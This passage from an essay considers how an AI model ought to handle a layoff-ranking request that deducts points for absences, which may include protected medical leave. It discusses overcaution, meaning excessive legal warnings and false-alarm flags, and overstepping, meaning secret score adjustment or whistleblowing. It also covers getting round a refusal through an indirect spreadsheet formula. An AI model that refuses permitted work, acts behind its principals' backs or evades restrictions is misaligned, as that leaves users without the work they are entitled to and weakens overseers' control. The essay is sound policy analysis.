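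An assistant that can also send the layoff notices should stop and check before sending them, since a notice is much harder to take back than a draft ranking. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told models to limit effects that can't be undone when they are unsure what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the current version moves the rule on side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. A company could presumably now tell its assistant to send the notices without checking.

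### What the flag should contain

A useful flag names the criterion, gives the reason and offers an alternative. For the deduction, it could read:

> I left the deduction for days absent out of this ranking because the absence column appears to include medical and parental leave, and US law generally bars employers from counting protected leave against people in a layoff. With the deduction, two people who took leave would move onto the list of ten and two others would come off it. If HR can separate protected leave from other absences, I can apply the deduction to the other absences. I recommend checking with an employment lawyer before using the list.

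That takes less than half a minute to read. It states the effect as a number of people, which is more likely to get attention than a general remark about legal risk. It uses "appears" because the assistant has inferred what the column contains, and it doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law.

For the yearly total, the flag can be shorter and needn't mention the law:

> Five people were away for part of the year, so their totals understate how fast they work. I have added a second ranking by requests resolved per week worked.

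An analyst who wants to keep the best performers has a reason to use the second ranking whatever the legal position is.

The warning should also appear in the file that contains the list, since people forward files more often than chats. That isn't always possible. According to OpenAI's 2025 text, some businesses feed a model's output straight into another program that needs a precise format, and the model can't tell whether a person will ever see the output. If the format only has room for a ranking, the assistant can return an error for the deduction, because someone will probably investigate a failed run but nobody would notice a warning that the program discarded.

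### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's rules matter most here because more managers in Resume Builder's survey relied on ChatGPT than on any other assistant. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the current version was issued on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A staff file with an unexplained absence column is one such situation.

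Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two values in the new Spec that bear on layoffs. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected". The 50 people in the analyst's file aren't users, but the ranking affects them more than it affects the analyst. These values are the clearest basis in the Spec for flagging the deduction on the workers' behalf.

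Other parts of the Spec support warning the employer for its own sake. According to Mowshowitz, a model should check with a person who might not endorse their request on reflection, and it can offer safer alternatives. This fits the case of an analyst who hadn't realised that the absence column included maternity leave. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI now emphasises violations of applicable law among the things its highest-level rules exist to prevent.

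OpenAI's October 2025 text treated users and third parties differently. It compared the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's own interests but respects the user's final decision. Separately, OpenAI wanted to prevent serious harm to "users or others" and told models to consider what third parties would plausibly want when interpreting an instruction. The text therefore gave an assistant a stronger reason to warn the employer about a lawsuit than to speak up for the worker who would lose a job.

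The 2025 text gives two examples of how the model should handle discrimination. When a user asked for a roommate advertisement with the words "no white people", the model was to write the advertisement without the exclusion and explain why. When a user asked for "no parents", the model was to write it as requested. The first example is close to the response recommended here for the deduction. The second is a poor guide for layoffs, because a rule that counts absence particularly disadvantages parents who took leave. The examples also don't follow legal categories closely. US housing law protects families with children too, though a federal appeals court has held that it doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

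OpenAI also has a broad commitment not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", which Mowshowitz says the update left unchanged. The phrase appears beside manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, so OpenAI probably meant something more political, though a layoff rule repeated across thousands of employers might count as scaled exclusion.

In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI gives two reasons why it doesn't want models to go much further on their own. The first is that people need to understand how and why AI is treating them as it does, so that they can raise concerns about fairness. Workers can only do this if they know that their employer used AI. The second is that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad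 level". That is a good reason for a model not to refuse a layoff because it disapproves of layoffs, but a much weaker reason to overlook an employer's use of a criterion that a legislature has already ruled out.

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new version for having many examples that have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The yearly total is a hard case because the request doesn't mention a protected status and whether the criterion is lawful depends on the court.

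Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. An approach based on character probably leaves more to the model's judgement in cases that no written rule covers. That could make the model more likely to flag the yearly total, but it could also make it harder for an employer to predict whether it will.

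Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft's 37-page draft code, which appeared on 14 September 2026, concentrates on human control of very capable AI and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), reports that models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If an employer's own rules barred counting medical leave, an assistant that followed this code would have to leave the analyst's task unfinished rather than count it. But human control of AI doesn't by itself protect the workers on the list, because the analyst is one of the people in control.

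Microsoft's terms for business customers cover the workers more clearly. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which Microsoft may since have replaced, bars illegal uses and uses that violate "the rights of others". But that duty falls on the employer and doesn't require the model to point out the legal risk.

### How to test whether assistants flag the problem

Published rules describe what developers aim for, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. The Spec covers everything from conflicting instructions to writing style, so a good overall score would be little evidence of how a model handles an absence deduction. The hiring experiments described earlier aren't much help either, because they measured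 how models chose and scored candidates. A model can rank people fairly when left alone but still apply an unfair criterion without comment when told to.

A direct test would be cheap. A researcher could give a model the same staff file with four versions of the request:

- Deduct for days absent, in a file that labels some absences as medical or parental leave.
- Deduct for days absent, in a file that gives no reasons but shows runs of 60 working days.
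- Rank by total requests resolved, in a file where five people were away for twelve weeks.
- Deduct only for days when someone failed to turn up and gave no reason.

A good assistant would flag the problem in the first three versions and give no warning in the last. Without the last version, a model that attached a legal warning to everything would get a perfect score.

Each version needs many runs, because a model's responses vary between runs. If a model flags the problem in 80% of 50 runs, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 200 runs, it is about 5.5. When a model reports leaving out the deduction, the researcher should recompute the ranking to check that it did. The researcher should then send a second message insisting on the deduction, to see how many models comply.

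It would also be useful to ask each model directly whether an employer may count medical leave against someone in a layoff, because a model may well answer correctly and still apply the deduction without comment.

### Does the case for flagging hold up?

The case for flagging depends on a few claims, each of which could be wrong.

One reason to flag the risk is that the employer would want to know, even if an analyst with a list due by five o'clock may not. Companies have lawyers check layoff lists to find this sort of problem. Flagging it can also save the company money. A worker who wins a claim under the Family and Medical Leave Act can recover lost pay and normally the same amount again, unless the employer shows that it acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds. For someone who earned $60,000 a year and was out of work for a year, that is $120,000 plus legal fees. If each flag leads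 the company to spend $600 on a lawyer's time, flagging pays for itself as long as it prevents one such award in every 200 cases.

Some employers know the law and want to get rid of people who were often ill. They would rather not hear about the legal risk, but they have no legitimate complaint if the assistant tells them.

An employer can read a flag quickly and can usually act on it with little effort when an alternative ranking is already available. Flags that turn out to be wrong do more harm.

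The claim that workers can't object in time is the strongest of the three. They aren't part of the conversation, and a layoff is hard to correct once notices have gone out, but a correction made before the list exists takes only seconds.

Other people might still catch the mistake. An employment lawyer would quickly spot the problem with "days absent" if shown the formula. But if the formula stays in the analyst's chat, the lawyer may see only ten names, and comparing the women and men selected from a department of 50 could easily show nothing unusual. Managers are an unreliable check because many sometimes let AI decide without review.

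The argument also assumes that the assistant can recognise the problem. That is reasonable for the deduction. For the yearly total, the assistant has to look for gaps in the data and realise how they affect the total, which a model won't necessarily do unless asked.

An HR consultant who fails to mention protected leave harms a few clients, but a widely used assistant that stays silent repeats the error in every layoff where a manager makes the same request. The assistant would also repeat excessive caution across those layoffs, so the objections to flagging matter as much as the case for it.

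### Objections to flagging

The most practical objection is that an assistant will raise false alarms. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests involving staff data, of which 20 use a criterion that penalises protected leave. If it flags 90% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980, it raises 18 justified flags and 49 unjustified ones, so about a quarter of its flags are justified. If it flags the same 18 but only 0.5% of the other 980, it raises about five unjustified flags, so almost four in five of its flags are justified.

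The assistant can get closer to the better figure by flagging a criterion only when three conditions hold: the decision could lead to someone losing their job, the criterion counts absence or depends on time at work, and the file shows or suggests that somebody was on leave. It shouldn't give a warning when an employer ranks staff by total output to plan next month's shifts, or when a layoff uses total output and the file shows that nobody was away.

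A second worry is that the assistant would be giving legal advice without the facts. It may not know which country the staff work in, whether their sites have enough staff for federal leave law to apply, or whether payroll has already removed protected leave from the attendance data. An overconfident warning could also lead the company to drop attendance altogether, and a reliable worker may then lose their job while a colleague with 30 unexplained absences stays.

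The assistant should say something the analyst can check, such as "The column appears to include medical leave," rather than "This violates federal law," which the analyst can't check. It can also offer to deduct only for unprotected absences, which keeps a legitimate criterion in use. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covered the February 2025 version, lists a rule telling models to provide information without giving regulated advice. Businesses building on OpenAI's models can change that rule, so a law firm could allow its assistant to go further, and an HR vendor might tell its assistant to avoid legal topics altogether. Even then, the assistant could point out the arithmetic fact that the deduction lowers the scores of people who were on medical leave.

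People also learn to ignore warnings they see too often. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its 2025 text that asking users to confirm trivial actions could lead them to confirm everything out of habit. If an assistant ends every HR answer with advice to consult a lawyer, the analyst will probably be skipping that line by the time it matters.

This is a good argument against routine warnings and for a rare, specific one. An analyst who has seen no legal warnings all month is more likely to read a warning that two people would move onto the list. The assistant should give it once, at the top, without repeating it in later answers about formatting the spreadsheet.

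Employers' lawyers might object most strongly that a warning creates a written record. A worker who sues can often obtain that record, because an analyst's chat with an assistant probably isn't confidential the way a test run by lawyers can be. An employer that saw the warning and went ahead would find it harder to show good faith and so avoid paying double. The time limit for suing under the leave law also grows from two years to three if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility.

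The objection that a warning creates evidence against the employer is weak here, because the employer's instruction to subtract points for days absent is already on record and is worse evidence than any reply to it. The warning harms only an employer that ignores it, and can help one that changes its formula show why it did so.

The objection has more force for the yearly total, because that request looks innocent on its own and a flag would prove that the employer knew of a fairer measure. An employer could reasonably set up its assistant to send such flags to its lawyer as well as, or instead of, the analyst's chat, since the warning would still reach someone who can act on it. But an employer can't reasonably expect the assistant to stay silent so that the company can later say it didn't know, because that would protect the company and leave the people on the list worse off.

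### If the employer insists

Sometimes the analyst insists because the assistant was wrong. If the analyst replies that payroll has already removed protected leave from the column, the assistant no longer has a reason to leave out the deduction and should apply it. It can first check quickly for entries that still look like protected leave. For example, an absence of 60 consecutive working days probably wasn't a series of minor illnesses and may be protected leave that payroll missed, so the assistant can ask about that entry.

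The analyst may reply that a lawyer has approved the criterion. The assistant can't verify this, and anyone could claim it. It should accept the answer for the yearly total, because a lawyer could reasonably approve that measure under some courts' rulings. For the deduction, it should give a specific explanation more weight than a bare claim of approval. If the analyst explains that these workers are in small offices hundreds of miles apart, each with too few staff for federal leave law to apply, the lawyer's approval becomes plausible. Disability and pregnancy law may still protect them, so the assistant should mention that in a sentence. If the explanation also covers those laws, the assistant can go ahead.

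If the analyst insists on the yearly total without giving a reason, the assistant should produce the ranking and leave its one-line note in the file. The law on such totals is unsettled, and it is up to the employer to decide whether to use a crude measure and to defend that decision.

The hard case is when the analyst replies that the column does include medical leave and that the company wants the deduction anyway. There is a serious argument for complying, because the assistant has given its warning, the analyst can do the subtraction without help, and courts exist to deal with employers that break the law. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's general approach as having the AI warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it.

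That approach makes most sense when the person who ignores the warning suffers the consequences, as when someone sends an angry email after being advised to wait. In the layoff, the analyst ignores the warning and a worker who had cancer treatment loses a job. Respect for the analyst's autonomy can't justify that, because the worker never had a choice. The assistant should therefore decline to apply the deduction, explain that it is declining only that part, and complete the rest of the ranking.

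OpenAI's rules seem to support the same answer, though not conclusively. The February 2025 rules include one against facilitating illicit behaviour, and the current version emphasises violations of applicable law. But an unlawful layoff is a violation by the employer, and it isn't clear that OpenAI meant the rule to cover a model that does arithmetic for someone else's decision. An explicit example about employment would settle the question.

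Declining will often fail to prevent the harm, since the analyst can still do the step in a spreadsheet. But someone at the company then has to do it personally, after a clear warning, and some people will ask a colleague first. The assistant shouldn't undo this by writing a spreadsheet formula that subtracts the same column. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now tells its models not to get around restrictions through indirect action, and providing the formula would be a simple case of that.

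The analyst might follow up with a worse request, such as asking the assistant to apply the deduction but describe it as "reduced capacity", or to write a reason beside each name that doesn't mention absence. The assistant should refuse both because they are meant to mislead the workers and any court that later reads the file. It should also refuse to disguise a ranking based on the yearly total, even though it would produce that ranking if asked openly.

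The assistant also shouldn't act behind the employer's back by adjusting the scores, writing to the workers or reporting the company to a government agency. In the 2025 text, OpenAI barred its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gave whistleblowing as an example.

The argument for reporting the employer outside the company is that the workers have no other way to find out, and that the assistant may hold the best evidence of what happened. But the assistant has seen only one file and one side of a conversation, so it can't tell whether the analyst speaks for the company or whether HR will reject the list tomorrow. A mistaken report would also expose workers' medical records to outsiders. And if managers expected an assistant to report them, many would stop giving it the details it needs to notice the problem.

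An employer can offer a better option by naming someone in HR or its legal department the assistant may send such problems to. The assistant would then be following the employer's instructions when it passed on the analyst's request, and someone with the authority to stop the layoff would see the request before the notices went out.
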